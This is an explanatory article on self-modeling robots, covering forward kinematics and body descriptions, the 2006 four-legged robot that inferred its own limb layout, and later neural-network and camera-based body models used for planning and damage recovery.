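# Self-modeling robots that learn the shape of their own bodies

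## What is a robot's self-model?

A self-model is a system's internal model of some part of itself, which it uses to predict or control that part. In robotics, the part is nearly always the body. Most robots depend on a description of their body that engineers wrote in advance. A self-modeling robot builds the description from its own movements and sensor readings, and can in principle rebuild it when the body changes. The best-known early example is a four-legged robot, presented by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson in 2006, that worked out how its parts fitted together.

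### Joints, links and a two-link arm

For most purposes, a robot's body is a set of rigid pieces, called links, connected by joints. A revolute joint turns like a hinge, and a prismatic joint slides like a drawer. Each of these adds one degree of freedom, an independent way for the robot to move, so the number of degrees of freedom is usually the number of powered joints. An arm needs at least six to put its hand at any point in any orientation, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Planar Kinematics* explains. The human arm has seven, not counting the fingers, and the extra one lets a person swing their elbow while their hand stays flat on a table.

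Sensors in the joints measure their angles. Roboticists call these readings proprioception, after the internal sense by which people and animals register their posture. For the humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), the readings include 29 joint angles and the direction its body faces. The readings go to the controller, the program that turns sensor readings and goals into motor commands.

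The position of the robot's hand depends on its joint angles, the lengths of its links, and how the joints connect those links. Forward kinematics is the function that uses the link lengths and connections to compute the positions of the body's parts from the joint angles.

Take a flat arm with two links that moves on a tabletop about a fixed shoulder. The upper link has length l₁ and makes an angle θ₁ with the x-axis. The forearm has length l₂ and bends away from the upper link by an angle θ₂. The two bends add up, so the forearm points in the direction θ₁ + θ₂, and the hand is at

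x = l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = l₁ sin θ₁ + l₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

With both links 30 cm long, θ₁ = 30° and θ₂ = 45°, the elbow is at about (26.0, 15.0) cm and the hand at about (33.7, 44.0) cm. The University of Illinois' *Robot Kinematics*, an online textbook chapter, derives these equations by multiplying matrices, one for each joint's change of coordinates. The same method works for longer chains, for bodies that branch into several limbs and, with larger matrices, for three dimensions.

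The equations use two kinds of number, which Hoffmann (2020) distinguishes in *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*. The lengths are long-term facts about the body and belong to the body model, while the angles describe the body's state at one moment.

Forward kinematics gives the hand's position for a given set of joint angles, but not whether a motor command will bring the joints to those angles. To predict that, a robot needs a dynamics model, which takes the current physical state and a motor command and predicts the next state. For the two-link arm, the state is the two joint angles and the speeds at which they are changing, and the command is the torque at each joint. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses "self-modeling" to mean learning a model of this kind.

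### Who writes the description

A person with a ruler can describe the two-link arm in about a minute, but real robots take longer. The usual convention describes each link of the iCub, a humanoid with the proportions of a four-year-old child, with two lengths and two angles. Hoffmann reports that the iCub's engineers essentially built the model by hand, copying the values from the computer-aided design (CAD) drawings. An industrial arm comes with its model already in the controller, where the customer may never see it.

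Many developers keep the description in a Unified Robot Description Format (URDF) file, a text file that lists each link with its shape and mass, and each joint with the two links it connects and the axis it turns about. *Understanding URDF* (Tola and Corke, 2023) surveyed 510 robot developers about these files. Of those who said where their files came from, 67% had written some by hand and 61% had got some from CAD software (respondents could choose both). Nearly a third found it difficult to create or change a file.

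Even finished files for the same robot can differ. In a companion paper with the same main title, Tola and Corke (2023) found 60 robots described by more than one source, and for 11 of them the descriptions gave different forward kinematics. Some of these differences may be harmless, since some files include extra links for the mounting or the tool.

A description of a robot's body that is accurate at delivery goes out of date. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that worn motors, loose joints, drifting sensors, a new payload or a replacement hand can all change the body without any signal to the controller. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) expect the problem to get worse as robots become more varied and work with less human maintenance.

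It is less clear whether a learned description is also more accurate than a good engineered one. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) fitted a model of a real six-jointed arm from joint readings, camera images and measurements of a marker on its hand. They supplied the order in which the joints connect. Over 15 postures, the learned model predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for the standard model after calibration. But when the arm reached without feedback for the 12 targets it could attempt with either model, the median miss was 6.0 mm with the learned model and 4.8 mm with the standard one, although the learned model also yielded usable postures for two more targets.

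### A shortened forearm

Suppose the two-link arm loses the last 10 cm of its forearm and nobody edits the file. At the same joint angles, the controller still computes a hand position of (33.7, 44.0), but a camera above the table shows the end of the arm at about (31.2, 34.3). These positions are 10 cm apart, and a decent model is usually off by only a few millimetres, so either the body has changed or a sensor is wrong.

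The gap runs back along the line of the forearm, at 75° to the x-axis, whereas a shorter upper link would have pulled the hand back along the 30° line. To find the new length, the robot can put the measured position and the angle readings into the two equations and solve for the lengths. The lengths appear only as multipliers, so the equations are linear, and a single measurement in one posture is enough to find both unknowns, l₁ = 30 cm and l₂ = 20 cm.

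Some postures, though, would not show which link had become shorter. When the arm is straight (θ₂ = 0), both links lie along the same line, so the camera would show only that their total length had dropped from 60 cm to 50 cm.

The calculation also assumes that the joint sensors are accurate. An intact arm whose true angles were about 8° and 79° would put its hand at the same spot, so two faulty sensors could explain the first measurement just as well as a cut forearm. Measuring a second posture separates the two explanations. If the robot moves the arm until its sensors read straight, a cut arm reaches 50 cm from the shoulder, while an intact arm with the same sensor errors reaches about 57 cm. Part of the problem is therefore choosing which movement to try next.

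The number of unknowns sets the minimum number of postures a robot has to try, and noise raises it. Chen and Tan studied this in a simulated seven-jointed arm with 34 unknown quantities. Each posture supplies six numbers (three for the hand's position and three for its orientation), so at least six postures are needed. In the simulation, four postures gave unstable solutions and eight brought the error below a millimetre.

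The iCub calibrates itself on the same principle, without an outside camera. In a routine Hoffmann describes, the robot touches its two hands together while both of its own cameras watch the point of contact. The body model gives one estimate of that point's position through the left arm and another through the right, and the cameras add their own. These estimates should all agree, so the robot uses any mismatch as the error to correct the model.

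### Trying out movements inside the model

The main use of a body model is planning. A planner, the part of the controller that works out movements in advance, often has to run the equations backwards, from a desired hand position to the joint angles that produce it. This is called inverse kinematics, and it can have several solutions. The intact two-link arm can reach (33.7, 44.0) with angles of 30° and 45°, or with 75° and −45°. The elbow is at (26.0, 15.0) in the first case and at about (7.8, 29.0) in the second.

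If there is a cup at (26, 15), the planner can compute where both links would lie in each posture, find that the first posture would hit the cup, and pick the second before any motor turns. It can then run the same check on the postures along the way. Chen and colleagues note that a standard motion planner needs a model of the body only to find a posture that reaches the goal and to test whether a given posture would hit something.

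A robot can use a dynamics model to rehearse whole movements. The controller outputs a command, the model predicts the next state, and the controller uses that prediction to choose its next command. This can continue for as long as the predictions stay accurate. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained walking controllers this way. The model had learned from a simulated robot's random movements, and the controller then practised only on the model.

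Errors in the model affect all of this. If the planner for the shortened arm still uses the old lengths, it will calculate a posture that should put the hand exactly on target, but the real hand will stop 10 cm away. No posture would work, because the target is 55.4 cm from the shoulder and the shortened arm reaches 50 cm at most. A planner with the right lengths would determine this without moving the arm.

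Chen and Tan measured a milder case of the same thing. They gave a simulated arm two models that differed only in the positions of the joint axes. According to each model, the planned postures would put the hand within about 0.03 mm of the target on average. When the arm carried out the plans, it missed by 2.3 mm with the better model and 7.6 mm with the worse one. Testing whether a model fits the body requires a measurement from outside the model, because the precision of the model's own answers is no evidence of fit.

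### Body schema and body image

The idea of an internal body model is older than robotics. In 1911 the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes proposed that the brain maintains a model of the body's posture, which later writers call the body schema. This largely unconscious model combines touch, vision and proprioception to guide action, as when someone swats a fly on their arm without working out where the arm is. The body schema differs from the body image, which is how a person perceives or thinks of their body, including their beliefs and feelings about it.

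The rubber hand illusion illustrates the difference between the body schema and the body image. An experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand at the same time. The participant begins to feel that the hidden hand is closer to the rubber one than it really is, which researchers attribute to the body schema. Many participants also start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, which belongs more with the body image.

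Roboticists borrowed the term "body schema" and broadened it. Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, observe that most robot body schemas include a structural description of the body, which the human literature often assigns to body image. Hoffmann goes further and compares robots to Ian Waterman, a man who lost touch and proprioception below the neck and had to relearn movement by watching his limbs and thinking about them. Robots, too, mostly rely on an explicit, accurate model of the body and have nothing like the unconscious schema. The comparison is loose, since a robot's joint sensors supply the proprioception that Waterman lost.

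### Body model, controller model, self-concept

A body model describes the robot's shape and how it moves. The flat arm's two equations and two lengths already form a small body model. They don't include what the arm is for or why it moves when it does.

A controller model represents the process that chooses the robot's actions. Suppose the arm's controller, given a choice of two postures, always takes the one with the elbow on the right. A second program that had learned this pattern would have a controller model, and could predict the choice for a new target without knowing either link's length. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, describes something close to this outside robotics. A neural network disables or swaps parts of itself, records the effect on its performance, and learns to predict the effect of changes it has not tried. Tomaszewski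 explicitly distinguishes this from robots that model their shape or physics.

A self-concept is a representation of oneself as an agent with goals, beliefs and a continuing existence, in a form that general reasoning can use. A robot with one could connect yesterday's damage to its forearm with a job it had agreed to do tomorrow, and conclude that it ought to warn somebody. *Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) sorts designs for artificial agents into ascending levels. Body calibration is at a low level, where the signals stay inside the control loop and the system cannot report them. Higher levels have persistent identifiers that link one episode to another, and the top level has a narrative self-model that represents the agent's own states, capabilities or history. It is not obvious what behaviour would prove that a robot had reached the top level.

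Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the learning advantage of a separate self-model may have contributed to the origin of human self-awareness. This raises the question of whether the demands of control are enough to produce self-models in robots, and perhaps in other AI systems, that nobody designed to have them. It also raises the question of how much a model of one's body differs from a concept of oneself.

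## How did a four-legged robot work out its own shape?

The two-link arm with the cut forearm was an easy case because its controller already had the order of the parts and lacked only two lengths. The four-legged robot that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson presented in *Science* in November 2006 started with less information. Lipson told Dunham of Reuters that, at the outset, "it could be a snake, it could be a tree". The robot's program had to work out how eight limbs connected to each other and to the main body, using little more than how the body tilted when the motors moved.

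The robot looked like a starfish. A companion paper, *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006), describes a body 14 cm square with a leg on each side. Each leg had an upper part 9.5 cm long and a lower part 12.5 cm long. The robot had eight motorized joints, one at each hip and knee, and each joint had an angle sensor. Two tilt sensors measured how far the body leaned sideways and forward or back. The angle sensors only confirmed that the motors had reached the commanded angles, so each action gave the program just two numbers to learn from, the tilt readings.

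### Fifteen candidate bodies

Each run began with an arbitrary action, a set of target angles for the robot's joints. The robot moved, and the program recorded the tilt of its body.

The program then produced 15 candidate body models. Each was a simulated robot with its eight limbs in a particular arrangement, subject to simulated gravity, friction and collisions. The program made each one perform the same action as the real robot and compared their tilts.

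*Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams* (Bongard, 2009) describes how a later version of the program improved the candidate bodies. The program starts with 15 random bodies. It copies each one and makes a small random change to one number in the copy, such as the number that decides which part a limb attaches to. The copy replaces the original if it reproduces the recorded tilts better, averaged over all the actions so far. Otherwise, the program discards the copy. It repeats this 200 times for each candidate before the robot moves again.

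After one action, many different bodies fit the data, so the program searched for a new action for which the 15 candidates predicted the most widely differing tilts. The robot performed that action, and the program refitted the candidates to all the results so far. After 16 such cycles, the program used the most accurate candidate to plan a gait.

The process was slow. Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured* reported that each movement took five seconds and that the researchers left 20 minutes between movements, so a run of 16 movements would have lasted about five hours. Bongard and Lipson (2014) write in *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience* that the movements look random to an onlooker, although the program picks each one for a reason.

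### Why test where the candidates disagree?

Imagine a simpler robot that lies flat and has three legs. Lowering a leg on the left pushes up the left side, so the body leans right, and a leg on the right does the opposite. The program already has leg 1 on the left, but it has no sides for legs 2 and 3. That leaves four candidates, which predict these leans:

| Candidate | Leg 2 | Leg 3 | Lower leg 1 | Lower leg 2 | Lower leg 3 |
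|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | left | leans right | leans right | leans right |
| B | left | right | leans right | leans right | leans left |
| C | right | left | leans right | leans left | leans right |
| D | right | right | leans right | leans left | leans left |

Lowering leg 1 would not distinguish between the four candidates, because they all predict the same result. Lowering leg 2 eliminates two candidates whichever way the body leans. If it leans left, C and D remain. They differ only about leg 3, so the next test is to lower leg 3.

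If the robot tests legs where the candidate shapes differ, it always identifies its shape in two tests. Picking a leg at random each time takes 4.5 tests on average, or about 2.7 if the robot never repeats a leg.

The real candidates predicted angles, so the program needed a measure of how far apart the predictions were. Bongard's 2009 version uses the variance of the 15 predicted tilts, calculated separately for sideways and forward-back tilt. If every lean in the table is 10°, the predictions for lowering leg 1 have a variance of 0, while those for lowering leg 2 (10, 10, −10 and −10) have a variance of 100. Unlike the example, the real program also refits wrong candidates instead of crossing them out.

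Bongard and Lipson had already used this method outside robotics in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (2005), where they inferred gene networks and the rules of simple grammars, among other things. The method is most appealing when experiments are slow, expensive or risky, as they are for a robot that could break a leg during a test.

Machine-learning theory recommends choosing the action that the candidate models disagree about most, but on a robot this turned out not to be the best choice. Bongard (2007), in *Action-selection and crossover strategies for self-modeling machines*, reported that other scoring rules found better training data. The 2009 paper describes one cause. Some actions leave the robot balanced on two of its upper legs, with its body level. A model with one leg slightly out of place may tip over in the same pose, so the result counts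 heavily against it even though it is nearly correct. To guard against this, the 2009 program makes a slightly altered copy of each candidate model and lowers the score of any action for which the copy and the original predict very different tilts.

A test can also be so hard that every candidate model fails it equally badly, which leaves no basis for choosing which ones to keep. Bongard and Lipson set such tests aside until the models had improved enough to explain them. Zykov, Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Co-evolutionary Variance Can Guide Physical Testing in Evolutionary System Identification*, likewise found that controlling the difficulty of the tests reduced the amount of physical testing.

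### The comparison with random actions

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson compared their method with two baselines. In the first, the robot performed 16 random actions, and the program then fitted its models to all the results at once. In the second, the program alternated between acting and fitting, as in the full method, but picked each new action at random. They ran each method 30 times before the damage and 30 times after, with 16 physical actions per run and similar amounts of computation (roughly 250,000 simulations in each run before the damage).

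| | Random actions, fitted all at once | Random actions, fitted one by one | Actions chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

The two baselines did about equally well before the damage, so alternating between acting and fitting made no difference by itself. The improvement came from the choice of actions.

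The evidence for that improvement is stronger in the errors than in the layouts. With only 30 runs per method, a lead of 13 to 7 or 8 in the layouts would occur by chance at least one time in ten even if the methods were equally good. The model errors had a standard deviation of less than 1.5 cm between runs, so a difference of more than 2 cm is very unlikely to be due to chance. After the damage, the full method's errors were also far more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.55 cm compared with about 3 cm for the baselines.

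But a typical run still did not produce a good body model. More than half of the runs with the full method ended with the wrong layout. If the 2006 error is the one Bongard defined in 2009, the models misplaced body parts on the flat robot by an average of 7.31 cm, more than half the length of a lower leg.

In the companion paper, the program had to infer the leg lengths and the direction in which each joint turned as well as the layout, and the robot adopted only random poses. Just one run in ten got every connection right. When the program knew the layout and had to infer only the lengths, four random poses were enough for fairly good estimates, provided the data included tilt.

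Bongard later found that robots can work out their shape in fewer cycles if they share models. The experiment used one physical robot to represent a team, adding different errors to its readings for each member. Without sharing, the program first found a correct layout in the 11th cycle. When two or three robots exchanged their best models, correct layouts began to appear after the fifth.

### Walking on the best of 30 models

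The robot walked using a model that the researchers selected from the 30 runs of the full method, so the model was not typical. They wanted to select it using only information the program had. The program could not compare its models with the real body, but it could check how closely the 15 candidates in a run agreed with each other. The researchers chose the run with the most agreement, which had converged on the correct layout.

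Agreement was only a rough guide to accuracy. Across the 30 runs, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.425, where 1 would be a perfect match. The runs' ranking by disagreement therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in their ranking by error. A single run took 16 actions, but the researchers chose from 30 runs, which took 480 actions in total.

To plan a gait, the program started from random movements and improved them on the chosen model until the simulated robot travelled well. The researchers repeated this 30 times, then tried the resulting gaits on the real robot, along with 30 random sequences of movements. Unlike the random sequences, the planned gaits showed a clear forward trend. The real distances differed somewhat from the predicted ones, which the researchers attributed mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could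 go either way. According to Scientific American, the intact robot threw its body forward rather like an inchworm. Ledford (2006), in *Injured robots learn to limp*, reported that the robot sometimes ended up sprawling or flipped onto its back.

The planning depended on each model being a simulated body, because the program can make a simulated robot walk and measure how far it gets. The sensors recorded tilt but not distance, so the planner could not have used a network trained only to predict sensor readings to find the gait that went furthest. People can also look at a simulated body to check whether the legs are in the right places.

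### The broken leg

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot had no sensor to detect a missing part, and its program could still send commands to the motor. The only sign of damage was that the body no longer tilted as the model predicted.

The program started modeling again from the model it had selected, choosing new actions by how much its candidate models' predictions differed. The remaining stump was 9.7 cm long, and the program's estimates of its length were off by 2.17 cm on average, a bit over a fifth. The better baseline was off by nearly half the length. The program then used the updated model to plan a new gait, and the robot hobbled forward.

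This second round of modeling was much easier than the first because the program kept the layout fixed and could change only the sizes of the limbs. The task was similar to finding the new length of the two-link arm's forearm. The program could not have modeled a jammed knee this way. There is also less evidence about how well the damaged robot walked. The researchers plotted where each of the 30 planned gaits ended for the intact robot, but presented only one gait, as an example, for the damaged one.

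### What the designers supplied

The program had a ready-made physics simulator and was limited to flat arrangements of exactly eight limbs, so Bongard and Lipson went too far when they wrote in 2014 that they had made no assumptions about the structure of the robot. Bongard estimated that there were still about 100,000 possible arrangements, Weiss reported in *Science News*.

The 2009 paper has a fuller list of the information built into that version of the program. The program started with the number of motorized parts, the shape and mass of each one, the rule that parts attach at right angles, and the direction in which a positive command turns a joint. The numbering of the parts also helped, because each part could attach only to the main body or to a part with a lower number. The first limb could therefore attach only to the main body, which was correct, and a guess about the second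 had a 50% chance of being right.

People also did some of the work during the experiments. In both the companion paper and the 2009 study, they took the tilt readings by hand. In the 2009 study, the modeling ran on a desktop computer, and a memory card carried the actions to the robot and the joint-sensor data back to the computer.

Weiss notes that the designers also chose the robot's goal, which was to travel as far as possible and was not part of the body model. Lipson told Dunham that the robot was not self-conscious, though he thought it was a step towards the kind of consciousness a cat has. The experiment gives little support for the claim about cat-like consciousness, since the program modeled only an arrangement of limbs. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger later used the robot as an example in his theory of self-models.

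### Earlier robots

Before 2006, robots that recovered from unexpected damage mostly did so by trial and error. In *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change*, Bongard and Lipson (2004) cite a robot that needed 400 trials and nearly seven hours to regain 72% of its performance. At the time, building a new model of the body looked like the obvious way to reduce the number of trials, though later methods did so without one.

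Bongard and Lipson's own system usually needed only four trials, although the "physical" robot in that study was also simulated. The program started with a correct model of the intact body and searched for changes that would explain the new sensor readings. It could choose from six kinds of change: a part breaking off, a part getting heavier, a weak motor, a faulty sensor, a jammed joint and a sloping floor. It could diagnose more kinds of problem than the 2006 robot, which could only resize the limbs in its self-model, but it never had to work out the body's layout.

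Other robots had learned models of their own motion. The closest earlier work, according to the companion paper, was a wheeled robot by Keymeulen and colleagues (1998). It stored examples of how its sensor readings changed after each motor command and used them to predict what would happen in situations it had already met. It had no description of its body and could not have distinguished its left wheel from its right.

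The FU-Fighters, a team of soccer robots, learned a more general model of this kind. They drove at up to 2 metres per second, and delays in the control system meant that a robot's real position could be 20 cm away from the position the controller used. To correct this, Behnke, Egorova and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of the moving robots. The network predicted each robot's real position from the positions, orientations and commands of the last six video frames, and the controller used that prediction instead.

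The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber considers the FU-Fighters soccer robots the earlier example of a resilient, self-modeling robot. In an account reposted as *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Selfmodeling Pdf* (2022), he calls the 2006 *Science* paper "possibly the second publication" on such a machine. He has a point if a dynamics model counts as a self-model, since the soccer robots learned how their bodies responded to commands. But their network predicted only where a robot would be and did not model how its parts fitted together.

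## How do robots learn their bodies with neural networks and cameras?

The 2006 robot's program chose among arrangements of parts that its designers had defined, and tested each one in a physics simulator they had supplied. From 2019, researchers replaced the parts and the simulator with neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match recorded data. Researchers then tried to do without other aids, such as depth cameras, joint sensors and a plain background, but they often had to supply something else instead.

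### An arm that practised at random

Kwiatkowski and Lipson's 2019 robot was an arm with four degrees of freedom. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) reports that the arm first moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training on these data, the arm's self-model matched the real arm to within about 4 cm.

To test the model, the researchers had the arm pick up objects from set places on the ground and drop them into a container. The arm succeeded every time when it corrected its position between steps (closed-loop control), and 44% of the time when it carried out the whole task from the model alone (open-loop control). The open-loop result is the better measure of the model, because an arm that corrects itself at every step only has to get each small step roughly right, which it can do with a fairly poor model.

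The researchers then swapped one of the arm's parts for a 3D-printed piece that lengthened the arm and changed the gripper's angle. The robot detected the change, retrained its model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

Evarts writes that the robot started with "zero prior knowledge of physics, geometry, or motor dynamics". The network had to learn these from data, but people had decided what it should predict. Schulze and Lipson (2023) point out in *High-Degrees-of-Freedom Dynamic Neural Fields for Robot Self-Modeling and Motion Planning* that its training examples included the position of the arm's hand. A model that predicts only the hand's position can't be used to check whether the elbow will hit a cup.

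### Does the body fill this point?

The model that Chen and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2022 covers the whole body. Its inputs are a point in space, X, and the robot's joint angles, A. Its output is the signed distance from that point to the nearest part of the robot's surface, which is positive outside the body, zero on the surface and negative inside:

signed distance = F(C(X), K(A))

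C and K are small networks that process the point and the posture separately, and F combines their results. If the model's output for a point is negative, the body fills that point. The model therefore works as an occupancy field, a function that takes a posture and a point in space and returns whether the body fills that point.

Suppose the links of the two-link arm are bars 4 cm wide, and the arm is in its usual posture of 30° and 45°. The point (10.5, 11.8) is 5 cm from the centre line of the upper link, so its signed distance is +3 cm. If the shoulder turns to 48°, the upper link covers the point and the signed distance drops to about −2 cm. If a cup stood at that point, a planner would reject the second posture because the arm would hit the cup.

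Chen and colleagues collected training data with four depth cameras around a real arm and one above it. A depth camera measures the distance to each visible surface. A program merged the five views into a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the arm's surface, and stored it with the arm's joint angles. Training pushes the network's output towards zero at these points. An output of zero everywhere would also satisfy that condition, so training adds a second condition, the Eikonal equation. Near the surface, the equation requires the output to rise by 1 cm for each 1 cm moved straight out from the body. The direction each patch of surface faces determines which side is outside.

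The researchers recorded 7,888 postures at about eight seconds each, or about 17.5 hours of movement. The trained model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. It also did better than reusing the recorded body shape from the most similar posture, which suggests it did more than memorize examples.

Modeling the robot's whole shape even improved predictions of the hand's position. The researchers kept the trained posture network K, added two small layers and trained only those to predict where the hand was. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for an identical network trained from scratch.

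With this model, people no longer had to choose in advance which parts of the body would matter, but they still had to calibrate the five cameras, mark out the workspace and supply joint readings. After training, the model needed only the joint angles. In Columbia Engineering's announcement, Lipson called self-modeling "a primitive form of self-awareness", though he added that this robot's version was trivial compared with a human's.

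### A dead motor and an extra stick

In one test on the real arm, Chen and colleagues unplugged a motor's data cable, which left its joint stuck at 90°. In another, they attached a plastic stick to the hand.

The program detected changes by comparing the body the model predicted with the one the cameras measured. If the mismatch was much larger than it had been for the intact arm at the same joint angles, the body had changed.

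To find the fault, the program then tried random sets of joint angles in the model and kept the set whose predicted body best matched the cameras' view. With the dead motor, the best match always had that joint at about 90°, whatever the command had been. With the stick, the best-matching angles agreed with the commands, so the motors were working and the body's shape must have changed.

When the two-link arm lost part of its forearm, a single measurement of the hand could not rule out two faulty joint sensors. A camera that recorded the whole arm could rule them out, because the faulty-sensor explanation would put the elbow about 11 cm from its actual position. Chen and colleagues report that a single 3D observation was enough for their diagnosis, but their program could choose only between a broken motor and a changed shape. They left cases with both faults for later work.

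Repairing the model took about 50 new observations and eight minutes of training on one graphics processor. Collecting those observations at the original rate of eight seconds each would add nearly seven minutes, far less than the first round of data collection took. However, the damaged robot still needed all five cameras around it.

### Turning a body model into a silhouette

An ordinary camera is cheaper and easier to set up than five depth cameras, but its images contain no distances, so there is no 3D data to compare with a 3D model. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, solved this by turning the model's output into a picture and comparing it with the camera's image. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their work in 2025.

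The researchers photographed four-jointed robot arms with one fixed camera. For each posture, a program converted the photograph into a silhouette, with 1 for pixels that showed the arm and 0 for the background. To predict the silhouette, the program traced a line from the camera through each pixel and picked 64 points along it. The network took each point and the joint angles and produced two numbers. One was a density, close to 1 if the body fills the point and 0 if not. The other was a visibility, which is high if the camera can see the point and low if something blocks the view.

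The program multiplied the two numbers at each point and added up the results to get the pixel's value. Here is a simplified ray with four points that passes through the arm:

| Point on the ray | Density | Visibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the arm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Front surface of the arm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inside the arm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the arm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1, so the predicted pixel belongs to the arm. Adding up the densities alone would give 2, or more for a thicker arm, but a silhouette has no value above 1.

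If the real silhouette has a 0 at that pixel, the prediction is wrong by 1. The program averages the squared errors over the whole image and changes the weights to reduce that average. Repeating this over thousands of postures gradually removes density from places where the arm never appears.

One silhouette does not fix how far the arm is from the camera, because a filled point anywhere along a ray from the camera gives the same pixel. The model needs other viewpoints, but the camera stays still, so Hu and colleagues used the arm's movement. Rotating the arm a quarter turn at its base gives the same picture as moving the camera a quarter of the way around it. The researchers wrote rotation formulas that let their program treat movements of the first two joints as movements of the camera. These formulas contain knowledge of the body's kinematics for half of the arm's joints, although the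 abstract describes the method as free of kinematic priors.

Training sometimes failed at the start. Most pixels in a silhouette image are background, so a network can get a fairly low error by predicting an empty image and may never improve from there. Hu and colleagues restarted training when this happened, and for the first 200 rounds they used only the middle of the image, where the arm filled a larger share of the pixels.

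Standard image rendering calculates a point's visibility from the density of everything between the point and the camera, rather than treating it as a separate output. Hu and colleagues got only black images when they tried this, but it worked for Schulze and Lipson, who trained a network on colour images of a simulated arm with seven joints and a rotating base. Their program treated only the base's rotation as camera movement, so the network had to learn the effects of all seven joints.

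A joint near the hand is harder to model because its position depends on every joint before it. Schulze and Lipson therefore included images in which only one joint moved, then two, and so on up to all seven. On 30 test postures, the predicted surface of the body was off by an average of 2.4 cm, or 1.94% of the workspace's height. The model gave the lowest densities to the parts furthest along the arm, so setting a high minimum density for what counts as filled would remove the hand before the base.

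Hu and colleagues could make that 3D measurement because they used a simulator. They had no 3D measurements of their real arms, so they could only compare silhouettes. The images were 100 pixels wide, and with the camera 1 metre from the arm, each pixel covered nearly 8 mm. They suggest that a higher resolution would make the model more accurate.

### From a target to joint angles

For inverse kinematics, the planner has to work backwards from a target to joint angles. It calculates the gradient, which describes how much the neural network's output would change if each joint angle changed slightly. The planner keeps the network's weights fixed, adjusts each angle in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

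Suppose the two-link arm's hand is at (33.7, 44.0) and the target is 5 cm to its left. Turning the shoulder by 1° would move the hand about 0.8 cm left and 0.6 cm up, about 0.7 cm closer to the target. Turning the elbow by 1° would move the hand 0.5 cm left and 0.1 cm up, 0.5 cm closer. The planner therefore turns both joints, the shoulder about one and a half times as far as the elbow. The hand is now slightly too high, so the planner recalculates the slopes and continues until the predicted hand position is on the target.

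With an occupancy field, the planner can also search for a posture in which any part of the body, not just the hand, touches the target. Chen and colleagues did this by reducing the signed distances at points on the target's surface. Schulze and Lipson increased the density at such points, and after each step they moved any out-of-range joint angle back within its limits.

Following gradients can leave the arm stuck in a posture that every small adjustment makes worse, even though a better posture exists elsewhere. Schulze and Lipson found that this could happen when the arm started far from the target. Chen and colleagues started from thousands of postures at once and kept the best result. Their planner took about three seconds to find a posture in which the arm touched the target, and about five seconds if the hand had to touch it.

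Hu and colleagues painted the robot's hand blue and trained a second version of their model on images of the hand alone. The planner located the hand by averaging the positions of the filled points, and the real arm traced a spiral using the planner's joint angles. When several postures could reach a point, the planner chose the one that required the least movement.

To avoid obstacles, a robot has to check its whole path for collisions. All three groups used the body model in a standard planner, which builds a tree of postures from the starting one and keeps only those in which the body would hit nothing. In Chen and colleagues' simulated test, the planner found paths for 95 of 100 tasks, and 92 of these paths reached the target without a collision. The reported success rate of 96.84% excludes the five tasks without a path.

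Their collision test could miss an arm that clipped one corner of an obstacle. The test adds up the signed distances at points all over the obstacle and reports a collision if the total is small enough, but points on the far side would add large positive distances. Schulze and Lipson instead use the highest density at any point in the obstacle, so one filled point is enough to reject a posture.

In all these tests, people chose the targets and gave the planners the position and size of each obstacle, which the body models do not include.

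### How many pictures does a bent arm need?

Hu and colleagues fitted their robot arm with a 3D-printed bent link to simulate damage from an overload. The arm's silhouettes in the camera images no longer matched the predicted ones, which revealed the change. The researchers then continued training the old model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images of the bent arm.

The error fell during training, and the predicted body again lined up with the real one. The researchers plotted the four recoveries as curves but did not say how many images would be enough. The small sets matter most in practice, because 10,000 images is as many as the researchers originally used for training and validation, so recovering with that many would require as much data collection as starting again. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 examples, but each was a 3D scan of the arm, which contains much more information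 than a silhouette.

### Leaves, pigeons and camera noise

Hu and colleagues got their silhouettes by painting the arm black and blue, putting it in front of a plain background and separating the colours. This method fails when the background contains dark objects. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) tested it on a similar four-jointed arm against leaves, pigeons and a cluttered laboratory. They scored each silhouette by dividing the area it shared with the correct one by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match would score 1. Colour separation scored between 0.15 and 0.25, while a neural network trained to label each pixel as robot or background scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The network removes the need for a plain background, but people must supply correctly labelled images to train it.

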